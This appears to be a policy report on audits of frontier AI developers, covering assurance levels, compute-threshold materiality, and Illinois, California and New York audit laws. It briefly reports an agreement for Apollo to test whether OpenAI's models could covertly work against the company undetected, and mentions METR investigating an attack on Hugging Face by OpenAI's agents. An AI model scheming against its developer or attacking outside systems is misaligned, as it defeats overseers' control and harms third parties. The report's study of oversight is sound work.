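The IAASB does not count agreed-upon procedures as assurance, because the auditor reports facts and leaves the reader to draw a conclusion. The auditor also has less responsibility than in an assurance engagement, where the auditor chooses the checks and must consider more of them if something unexpected turns up. Someone else chooses the checks for agreed-upon procedures, so the usefulness of the result depends on how well they were chosen.

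For limited assurance, the auditor looks for places where a material error is likely and does enough work there to reach a meaningful level of confidence. If nothing looks suspicious, the auditor can stop there. If something suggests that the figure may be materially wrong, the auditor has to keep investigating until the doubt is resolved, or report that it could not be.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor must also understand the company's internal controls over the figure and confirm that they exist by doing more than asking about them. When no other check would give enough evidence, the auditor must test whether the controls worked. Firm D's job logs are probably such a case, because they sit on the firm's own systems and nobody can spot a deleted entry by reading the entries that remain. An auditor could find out who can delete or rename jobs, then pick some training jobs mentioned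 in engineers' messages and check whether the logs include them.

An auditor's conclusion isn't certain, because auditors test samples and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The IAASB describes reasonable assurance as high but not absolute, and limited assurance as substantially lower.

Limited assurance also covers a wide range, from slightly more than a trivial amount of extra confidence for readers to just short of reasonable assurance. An auditor who spent three days on phone calls and one who spent two months testing could word their conclusions identically, so readers need the summary of work that accompanies every limited assurance conclusion. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) gives only the general structure of that summary, explaining that readers learn little about a particular engagement from standard wording.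 A legislature that required limited assurance on a compute figure without listing any minimum checks would largely leave the auditor to decide how much to check.

### Why a weaker conclusion still needs criteria

Limited assurance gives a weaker conclusion and requires less evidence than reasonable assurance, but it doesn't solve the problem of claims that nobody yet knows how to measure well. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor needs criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are unsuitable for limited assurance too.

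A developer might claim that its model would give a novice no meaningful help in making a weapon. Without agreed criteria for "meaningful help", an auditor cannot properly give either kind of assurance about that claim. Under the standard, an auditor in this position must turn the work down unless a law requires it. An auditor who goes ahead because of such a law must not state that the engagement followed the standard. Illinois requires large developers to hire an auditor but doesn't require any particular firm to accept the job, so a cautious accounting firm might refuse.

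The standard allows an auditor to take on only the parts of a claim for which suitable criteria exist, and to give a separate conclusion on each part, with different levels of assurance. For a virology test, an auditor might give reasonable assurance that the developer reported the score correctly and limited assurance that it left out no other runs. The auditor would then have to make clear in the report that it gives no conclusion about novices.

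An auditor who can't give a clean conclusion has three options. Suppose Firm D kept no usable logs for its reinforcement learning, which makes up about a third of its total. The auditor could give a qualified conclusion, which accepts the figure "except for" that part. If the gap is too large for that, the auditor disclaims, which means the report gives no conclusion. An auditor who has enough evidence and believes the figure as a whole is materially wrong gives an adverse conclusion.

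A law that attached consequences only to adverse conclusions would reward developers for bad record-keeping. A developer that keeps careful records and makes a large mistake gets an adverse conclusion, while one that keeps poor records gets a disclaimer, which sounds less damning.

### Materiality near a threshold

Every assurance conclusion depends on materiality, the size of error that would change a reader's or regulator's decision. An auditor who finds a smaller error can still give a clean conclusion. The IAASB leaves the size to the auditor's judgement, but it wants auditors to look beyond percentages and consider, for example, whether an error affects compliance with a law, whether it was deliberate, and how the result compares with any threshold.

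Firm A, the invented company far above the Illinois threshold, has trained a model using 5×10^26 operations. An error of 8×10^24 would be 1.6% of its figure and would change none of its duties. Firm A would fall outside the law only if the true total were less than a fifth of the reported one.

An error of the same size would change whether Firm D counts as a large frontier developer. Its reported total of 9.2×10^25 operations is only 8×10^24 below the threshold, so the firm would cross it if that figure were about 9% too low. A wrong estimate of utilisation could alone produce such an error. The main run took about 6.2×10^25 operations if utilisation was 40%, but 7.1×10^25 if it was 46%, which would raise the total to 1.01×10^26, above the threshold.

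Small errors can also add up. Suppose Firm D left out a restarted training run, some reinforcement learning and a late round of fine-tuning, each of 3×10^24 operations. None of these alone would take it over the threshold, but together they would. Auditors allow for this by looking for errors well below the size that would matter on its own. The IAASB also suggests further checks when a result is acceptable but close to the limit, giving the example of a test that finds a 9% error rate where the rules permit 10%.

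The usefulness of an auditor's conclusion also depends on how much error the rules allow. If Illinois copied the European Commission's 30% margin, an auditor could correctly give the strongest conclusion, reasonable assurance, on Firm D's total, and the state still wouldn't know whether the firm had crossed the threshold.

Illinois could instead have developers declare that their total is below 10^26 and have auditors give a conclusion on that declaration. For a developer that reports 4×10^25, limited assurance might well be enough, because the declaration would be false only if the true total were at least two and a half times the reported one. Firm D's auditor might have to issue a disclaimer, declining to give a conclusion. The state could treat a developer that receives a disclaimer as covered until it produces better records.

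Omissions and misleading wording can also be material. A regulator deciding whether to ask for more testing of GPT-5.6 Sol would probably want METR's three time-horizon estimates, so there is a good case for treating their absence from OpenAI's system card as material.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Accounting standards don't specify how deeply an auditor should look inside an AI company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this, and at each higher level the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

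| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust | Expected to be feasible (as of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Can query several versions of one system, with some safety filters on or off; sees a few internal documents | Most of what the company states about itself | Already |
| AAL-2: moderate assurance | Months at least | Some access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of training and test logs; compute records; safety documents; staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
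| AAL-3: high assurance | Several years | Full access to all models; training data; detailed compute accounts; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4: very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the chips themselves; several independent teams; surprise inspections | That nobody is using a completely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

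The AALs are easy to confuse with the accounting terms "limited assurance" and "reasonable assurance", which describe how confident an auditor is in a defined statement. The AALs also depend on how much of the company the auditor has examined. In three weeks, an auditor might become very confident that a developer reported one test score correctly but still know little about the company's other models. The engagement could give reasonable assurance on the score and still be at AAL-1.

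Brundage and colleagues built breadth into the levels because they worry about what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company and readers apply the finding to the rest. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a company's flagship chatbot has good safeguards, but the company's engineers might use a more capable internal model with fewer. Or a company might protect its public service well but leave the computers that store its model weights exposed to thieves.

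The sample conclusions get stronger as the levels rise. At AAL-1, an auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This is close to the wording of limited assurance. At AAL-2, the auditor might confirm that others can reproduce the company's test results and that the company followed its release procedure. At AAL-3, the auditor might confirm that the company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size.

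For compute figures, the difference between the second and third levels matters most. An AAL-2 auditor sees records of how the company allocated its compute but cannot rule out a hidden training run. Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take claims about compute on trust, because fully accounting for how a company used its chips is technically hard. An auditor could still use Firm D's logs and invoices to check the size of a run the firm had declared.

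Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for now and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers. That group could include any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They set no date for requiring the top two levels, which they say need research and trials first. They suggest that governments might eventually need AAL-4 to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

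The estimate for AAL-2 now looks optimistic. It depended on investment in standard methods and in ways to protect companies' secrets, and in September 2026 there was still no agreed standard for a rigorous audit. AAL-1 is available, but an auditor at that level would probably miss model abilities that only skilled testers can draw out, differences between a company's documents and its practice, and anything the company deliberately hid.

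Cost is a smaller obstacle for large developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 engagement $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. Even the top two levels would cost only around 1% of revenue for a company just above the Illinois revenue threshold.

The proposal also differs from ordinary auditing in how long a conclusion lasts. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor has no duty to do further work after the date of the report, but an AI developer may change its model, its safety filters or the model's tools a week later. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions on which each finding depends, and the finding to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. They would combine periodic reviews of slow-moving matters, such as governance, with new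 checks after major releases and automated monitoring of the systems on sale.

### What an Illinois auditor must check

DLA Piper (2026) notes that the laws of California, New York and Illinois are very similar apart from the audit, so the wording of the Illinois audit clause matters a lot. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) accurately calls the audit a compliance audit. The text enacted by the Illinois General Assembly requires a large developer to hire a third party every year, from 2028, for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". This is Section 10, which deals with frameworks and reports. Several of the law's other duties are in other sections.

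| Subject | Does the audit cover it? |
|---|---|
| Writing, publishing, updating and following a safety framework | Yes |
| Publishing a report on each new model, with summaries of its risk assessments | Yes |
| Sending the state summaries of risks from internal use | Yes |
| Avoiding materially false statements about catastrophic risk or the framework | Yes |
| Reporting critical safety incidents to the state | Not directly |
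| Registering with the state and naming the company's owners | No |
| Protecting employees who report dangers | No |
| The compute and revenue figures that decide who is covered | No |

Illinois's audit clause strangely omits incident reporting. The law lets developers comply through a federal law instead if the state judges that law equivalent, but the federal law must require audits of both catastrophic-risk assessments and incident reporting. An Illinois auditor may still cover incident reporting indirectly, because a developer's framework must describe how it identifies and responds to incidents, and the auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework.

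Suppose Firm A's framework commits it to testing, before release, whether each model can help with biological weapons. Firm A reports that a new model answered 40 of 100 questions correctly and concludes that the model poses little risk. The auditor can confirm that Firm A ran the test on time and published the required summary. If the logs show 60 correct answers, Firm A has probably broken the ban on false statements, and the auditor should report it.

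Now suppose the logs do show 40, but the testers made little effort to draw out the model's abilities. The conclusion about risk could be badly wrong. But Illinois exempts a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable under the circumstances. There is no agreed standard for elicitation, so Firm A could argue that its testing was reasonable, and the auditor might find that it had complied. The auditor would also have to decide whether Firm A acted in good faith, which is closer to a judge's work than an accountant's.

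The audit covers the truth of some statements, but other false figures could fall entirely outside it. If Firm A published the wrong training compute in a system card, the figure would probably not count as a statement about catastrophic risk or the firm's framework, so the audit would not cover it.

Developers also write many of the criteria. Illinois requires a developer's framework to describe its approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous abilities, but the state doesn't set those thresholds. If Firm A promises to run a named test before every release, an auditor can check whether it did, but there is much less to check if the firm only promises to test "as appropriate". A developer that expects an audit has a reason to make vaguer promises, particularly since it can be fined for failing to follow its own framework.

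### How strong the Illinois conclusion must be

The Illinois law does not specify whether the auditor should give limited or reasonable assurance. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the law names none. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" normally refers to rules for auditing financial statements, which don't cover how to judge an AI safety framework. A court or the attorney general might accept ISAE 3000 or a similar American standard instead. Either covers how to plan the work and word the conclusion, but not what makes a safety test good.

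Other parts of the clause point towards reasonable assurance. The auditor must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", and saying that nothing suspicious turned up doesn't quite do that. The report must include a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce the rules. Under ISAE 3000, auditors often skip internal controls when they give only limited assurance. The lead auditor must also sign to certify the results. The IAASB explains that "audit" ordinarily means an audit of financial statements, which provides reasonable assurance, so the word raises expectations too.

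"Substantially complied" calls for a judgement about materiality, and Illinois gives no definition. The IAASB discusses a similar case, in which an organisation follows nine provisions of a law and breaks the tenth, and the auditor has to consider how important the tenth is. If Firm A published one report two days late, most auditors would presumably still find substantial compliance. If it skipped a biological test and released the model anyway, they should not find it, even if everything else was in order. A useful Illinois conclusion might read: "In our opinion, Firm A substantially complied with Section 10 in 2028, except that it released one model before completing the cyberattack test required by its framework."

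Most jurisdictions that require assurance on sustainability reports, or plan to, are starting with limited assurance and intend to move to reasonable assurance later, according to the IAASB. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have an independent audit every year, and the Commission's rules required reasonable assurance from the first round. Auditors give an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If they can't reach an opinion on some part, they must explain why.

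Illinois has no such rule for a withheld conclusion, and its auditors may need one. Without it, an auditor who lacks evidence or criteria on some point must call the developer compliant, report a deviation that may not exist, or depart from the form of report that the law seems to provide for. The EU example also shows that setting the level of assurance by law has limits. Platforms must assess and reduce "systemic risks", a phrase about as open-ended as anything in the Illinois law, and requiring reasonable assurance doesn't establish how much reduction is enough.

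### Access, independence and what the public sees

An Illinois auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. This is a strong right to documents, but the clause doesn't expressly mention interviewing staff or testing a model, although an auditor could argue that both are necessary. An Illinois audit might therefore cover a company's governance as broadly as an AAL-2 audit but include less testing than an AAL-1 audit. An auditor who only read documents could confirm that Firm A had recorded a test score, but not that the model would get the same score again.

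To protect trade secrets or security, the developer may also require the auditor to work with these materials on its premises and limit note-taking and copying. This could make it hard to meet ordinary professional standards such as ISAE 3000, which requires an auditor to keep records that let an experienced outsider understand what the auditor did, what evidence there was, and how it led to the conclusion. One solution is to keep the full working papers in a secure room at the developer's offices, where a reviewer could inspect them. The contract would need to stop the developer from altering or destroying them.

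The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The report must list the people who worked on the audit and disclose any conflicts of interest. It must also disclose the methods used and the information reviewed, which readers can use to judge how much work went into the conclusion, whatever level of assurance the auditor chose.

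Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a developer could hire an auditor in January 2028 and receive the report well over a year later without clearly breaking the rule.

The developer makes the redactions and writes the summary. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The state may ask for access to the report, but even then the law permits redactions. The developer must keep an unredacted copy as long as it deploys a frontier model and five years afterwards, so the attorney general could presumably try to obtain it in a lawsuit.

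A reader who sees a blacked-out paragraph under "material deviations" won't know whether Firm A missed a deadline or skipped a test. Illinois could let developers redact the evidence but require them to publish the auditor's full conclusion and a short, auditor-approved description of each material deviation. In the rare case where even that description would be dangerous, the developer could give the unredacted version to the attorney general.

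## Who is qualified and independent enough to audit

An auditor of a frontier developer must understand both auditing and frontier AI, and be free to publish findings the developer dislikes. Few organisations meet all three requirements. The people who know most about testing frontier models depend on developers for access to those models, while the big accounting firms know how to audit but would have to bring in most of the AI expertise.

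### The supply of auditors in late 2026

Most of the outside groups that test frontier models are small non-profits, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). METR is among the best known. Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, and it had 20 employees by early 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. It received $13.6 million in 2024. In August 2026 it announced it had raised about $71 million in six months, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*.

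Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's Elizabeth Barnes still struggled to find enough researchers after raising money. Writing on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, she explained that METR has to compete with frontier developers for the people it needs. METR has also hired from leading PhD programmes, according to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), but new graduates need time to learn how developers train and protect their models.

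On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to study whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this.

The size of that team gives a rough idea of how many people the Illinois audits might need. Six people for four months is 24 person-months. If ten developers each needed that much work every year, the total would be 240 person-months, or 20 people working full time. But Apollo is examining only one kind of risk. An auditor who also wanted to rerun tests on biology and cyberattacks and check the company's records might need four such teams per developer, or 80 people in all. Even a large accounting firm, which could easily hire 80 people, would have trouble finding that many with the right knowledge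 who didn't already work for a developer.

For-profit testers can raise money from investors, which creates its own conflicts of interest. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, had Anthropic as an investor in 2025. If Anthropic still holds shares, the Illinois rule on financial interests would stop Goodfire from auditing Anthropic. Goodfire could audit OpenAI, but OpenAI might reasonably object to an auditor partly owned by its main rival.

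Accounting and certification firms have experienced auditors, insurance, and long-standing rules on independence. Illinois would let them contract with AI safety experts, so an accounting firm could check the records and sign the report while a specialist group tested the models. International auditing standards allow this division of work, but the firm that signs remains responsible for the conclusion and must know enough to judge the specialists' work.

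Business groups including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). They were opposing an audit bill, so they had a reason to describe it negatively. But their complaint that auditors lacked rules of professional conduct was fair, and California passed two laws on the subject two months later.

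### Registration, accreditation and licensing

Governments and standards bodies can recognise auditors in several ways, and a reader who confuses them may trust an auditor too much.

| Type | What someone checks in advance | Who may do the work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | That the auditor has supplied the required information | Varies; under California's AB 1405, only registered auditors | AB 1405 |
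| Accreditation | That the auditor is competent and independent, judged against a published standard | Usually anyone, though only accredited bodies may claim the status | ISO/IEC 42006 |
| Licensing | That the auditor meets the state's conditions for practising | Only licence holders | California's accountants |

Registration makes auditors easier to find and to complain about, and accreditation gives buyers some evidence of quality. Licensing can do both, and auditors who lose their licence can no longer audit. It needs the most preparation, because the state has to decide what a competent auditor must know before it can refuse anyone a licence.

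### California's registry of auditors

California Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and its companion, SB 813, on 9 September 2026. From January 2029, AB 1405 will make it illegal to offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The governor has since ordered the agency to set up the registry sooner.

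A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. Someone who checks whether Firm A, the invented large developer, followed the safety framework it published under California's law would have to register. A laboratory that tests whether Firm A's model can write malicious software probably would not, because it examines the model, not Firm A's compliance. Auditors must list the California laws they work under, so "state law" presumably means California law. If so, the registry wouldn't cover an audit under Illinois law, even one carried out in San Francisco.

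California doesn't require frontier developers to have an audit either. Auditors on the registry may instead get their first mandatory work from chatbot companies, because another new law, SB 1119, requires those companies to have independent child-safety audits (Mondaq, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

To register, an auditor supplies contact details, any accreditations, a description of its services in up to 500 words, and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor uses and give the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. Auditors do not have to pass an examination. The law requires the members of each audit team to have the necessary skills between them, but the state would normally learn that a team lacked them only after someone complained. The agency must state on its website that registration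 is not an endorsement.

The independence rules are more demanding:

- An auditor must not have a financial, business or employment relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as one.
- An auditor must not assess systems or controls that it designed, built or operated for the developer.
- People working on an audit must not seek or accept a job with the developer while the audit is under way.
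- An auditor must not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the developer in the matters under audit.

An earlier draft would have barred auditors from joining a developer for 12 months after auditing it. The final text drops this ban, so an engineer can apply for a job at a developer immediately after auditing it. Auditors come from the same small group of specialists that developers recruit from, and those who hope to work for a developer may be reluctant to write a harsh report on it. But the ban would have discouraged researchers from becoming auditors. Applying it only to the people who lead an audit would be a sensible compromise.

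Another difficulty is that former employees may still own shares in the developer. AB 1405 applies its rule on financial interests to "the auditor", which it defines as the person or firm doing the assessment, so it is unclear whether shares owned by one member of a firm's team would count. The agency could settle this with a short regulation.

Auditors must keep their reports and the supporting documents for at least ten years. Each report must describe anything in its scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access. This is probably the law's most useful rule for readers, since a developer that refuses to show its test logs can expect the refusal to appear in the report.

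The law considers licensed accountants, unlike other auditors, to meet its reporting and independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. Those standards cover conflicts of interest in detail and require accountants to be competent for the work they accept, but they were not written for frontier AI. The California Board of Accountancy, which investigates complaints about accountants, may struggle to judge whether one should have noticed a badly designed biology test.

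If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. AB 1405 itself sets no fines.

### Designated verifiers and the proposal to license them

SB 813 adds a voluntary status on top of registration. The agency will designate some auditors as independent verification organizations, which have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must write the criteria and consider at least whether an applicant can assess risk, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest, and is free of the assessed company's control. A verifier may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result.

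The agency must also write procedures for suspending verifiers or ending their designation, and these procedures must take account of misleading reports, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity matters because a verifier may hold a developer's secrets or dangerous test questions, which would make it an attractive target for thieves.

Descriptions of SB 813 can mislead because legislators rewrote it several times. In an early version, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify models, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If someone sued over harm caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A later version would have created a seven-member state commission to set safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could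 not have expertise in every field where people use AI.

The legislature dropped the commission and the presumption. The agency will instead consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. In court, an audit is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Because a certificate no longer brings a strong legal defence, developers have less reason to hire a verifier than under the early version, and less reason to look for a lenient one.

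Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 the first law of its kind in the nation (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Virginia's governor had approved an act on independent verification organizations five months earlier, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 797* (2026), so the claim is true only if the Virginia act is a different kind of law.

In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency, advised by four outside experts, recommended mandatory independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state would also license verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that lost their independence or technical expertise, CalMatters reports. The agency asked California to consider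 having officials assign verifiers to developers, and proposed a surcharge on audit fees to pay for a public computing service. All of this would need new legislation.

The power to revoke a licence would give the state more control over auditors than a registry does. But if the state sets a standard that few people can meet, it may end up with two or three licensed verifiers and no real choice between them. It could reduce this problem by licensing verifiers for particular subjects, so that a group that understands computing records could check training compute without having to employ a virologist. The proposed surcharge, however, would make a scarce service more expensive.

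### What ISO/IEC 42006 accredits

In July 2025, the standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard for accrediting AI auditors. It sets requirements only for organisations that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI work.

National accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in Britain, check certification bodies against ISO/IEC 42006. The certification bodies then check companies against ISO/IEC 42001 and certify those that pass. ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific rules to the general ones for certifying management systems, including rules on what auditors must know and how much time an audit needs.

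A certificate from an accredited body would be decent evidence that Firm A assigns responsibility for AI risks, reviews them regularly and corrects problems it finds, but not that its training compute was 5×10^26 operations or that its model is bad at planning cyberattacks. The certifier doesn't have to test any model, and the standard doesn't require expertise in biological weapons or in drawing out a model's hidden abilities.

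Other ISO standards fit those jobs better. Accreditation bodies use ISO/IEC 17025 to assess testing laboratories and ISO/IEC 17029 to assess organisations that verify claims, such as a factory's reported emissions. A compute figure is a similar claim, so an accreditation body could in principle assess compute verifiers under ISO/IEC 17029. Someone would first have to write the counting rules for verifiers to apply.

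Illinois requires auditors to assess internal controls in detail, and it could accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence on those controls. An audit that relied on the certificate alone would omit most of what readers want to know.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City requires audits of some AI tools but doesn't require the auditors to have a licence, accreditation or registration. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to screen applicants or employees. It requires them to have an independent auditor check each tool for bias every year, and to publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. For example, if it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Auditors must be impartial and have no part in making or using the tool.

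In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for the audit reports and applicant notices the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The law applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer with no posted audit broke the law or didn't have to follow it.

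Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved in the scheme for *Auditing Work*, also published in 2024. Auditors said they had great difficulty getting data from employers and from the companies that sell the tools. People in the field also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and those who called themselves auditors offered quite different services.

The city had trouble checking compliance as well. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

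California's registry would fix some of this, since the public could see who the auditors were and what procedures they claimed to follow, but it wouldn't give auditors access to data. Illinois gives auditors better access, and its thresholds leave developers less room to decide that the law doesn't apply to them, except when their compute is close to the threshold. But the comptroller's finding suggests that Illinois also needs officials who can recognise a poor audit report.

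### Who should choose and pay the auditor

| | Who chooses | Who pays | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's choice | The developer | The developer | The auditor may soften its findings to be hired again |
| State assignment | A public agency, from an approved list | Developers, through a common fund or fixed fees | Officials may choose badly, and there may be few auditors to choose from |
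| Government testing | Nobody; public employees do the work | Taxpayers or a levy | Governments may lack staff, or have interests of their own |

Illinois lets the developer choose and pay its auditor, and SB 813 allows the same. A developer probably knows which outsiders understand its technology, and it has to trust them with its secrets. The usual objection is that auditors want repeat business. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, yet one of its staff, Rif Saurous, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers.

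The pressure on METR must therefore come mostly from its need for access that only developers can grant, rather than from fees. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, only OpenAI could give it access to unreleased models, internal logs and the staff who ran the agents. METR does also use free computing from developers, including about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI provided for this investigation, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). This is awkward, but METR could have paid for the computing itself, since the credits were worth less than 1% of the $71 million it raised in 2026.

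The agreements OpenAI signed in November show how much outside scrutiny a developer will accept voluntarily. Apollo, one of the assessors, will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The blogger Zvi praises the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but points out that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

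Employees also have to feel free to talk to auditors. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to answer an auditor's questions. A law could help by protecting anything an employee tells an appointed auditor in good faith.

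The researchers and evaluators who signed September's letter in favour of standards also proposed a way to weaken a developer's influence over its evaluators while still letting it choose them. They asked developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff, according to Jefferson Public Radio. A group that softened its findings would risk another group publishing the full version. But using several groups for every model would use up the scarce supply of testers much faster.

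Fairly good evidence supports having the state assign auditors, though it comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories. For about half of them, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

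The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. The repeat measurements may have mattered a great deal, and it is easier to remeasure smoke than to recheck an opinion about whether a model could help a terrorist. Gujarat also had plenty of auditors who could do the same job. If only three groups can test for biological risk, random assignment leaves the state with little choice, and one of the three may have a conflict of interest.

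California could still borrow much of the design. It could assign auditors from a list for each subject, let a developer reject one candidate for stated reasons, and have a second group repeat a sample of the tests. Both Anthropic and Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists favour pooled funding, which pays evaluators from a common fund. Developers would then no longer pay their auditors directly, but auditors would still need access, so the law would also have to entitle the assigned auditor to see models and records and to interview staff.

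Governments can also do the testing themselves, as the UK's AI Security Institute does with developers' agreement. Public employees don't need a developer's repeat business, but governments face the same shortage of specialists as METR and usually offer lower salaries. They can partly make up for this by paying for outside help. METR has a small contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks, and the EU appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026.

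A government may also have reasons to be lenient with a developer, especially if its armed forces use the developer's models or it sees the company as a national champion. Publishing the results and protecting the testing body by law from interference by ministers would help.

The best argument for government testing is that some tests require a security clearance. To judge whether a model's answers about nuclear weapons reveal too much, testers need access to classified information. In the United States, federal agencies decide who gets a clearance, so Illinois and California can't clear an auditor themselves. The agencies normally clear only citizens, and many AI researchers are foreign nationals. Private firms can hold clearances, as defence contractors do, but they need a federal agency to sponsor them. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal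 agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, to test its models. State laws could accept a statement from such an agency in place of an auditor's conclusion on nuclear risk.

The three models can coexist. A developer could reasonably choose the auditor of its compute figure, because the state can have someone else repeat the calculation from the same records. Assigning the auditor matters more for claims about biological and cyber risk, where a lenient auditor can choose a lenient method that is hard to prove wrong.

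### When a developer finds nobody qualified

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks. They are excused if a model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they can't find a suitable evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that can't find an evaluator must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

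Excusing developers that can't find a qualified evaluator is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, because otherwise a developer might hire an unqualified one just to comply. But a search can also fail because the developer offers poor terms. If a developer offered evaluators two weeks, no access to internal documents and a contract that let it block publication, the good ones would probably decline, and the developer could report that it had found nobody.

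Regulators could guard against this by asking for the terms Firm A offered, the names of the applicants, and its reasons for rejecting them. They could also keep their own list of available evaluators and send it to any developer that claimed it had found none. If several developers then reported failed searches on the same subject, regulators would know where to spend money on training.

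## When independent checking should begin

Illinois has set a date for the first mandatory audits of frontier developers. California has set dates for recognising auditors but doesn't yet require frontier developers to hire one. Audits under the main federal bill would start at least a year after Congress passed it.

### Dates in law and in bills

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Date | What happens |
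|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law | 1 May 2027 | Deadline for the state to publish its criteria for verifiers |
| California AB 1405 | Law | 1 December 2027 | Deadline for the state to open its registry of auditors |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a firm qualifies, if later | Large developers must hire an auditor every year |
| California AB 1405 | Law | 1 January 2029 | Unregistered auditors may no longer do covered audits |
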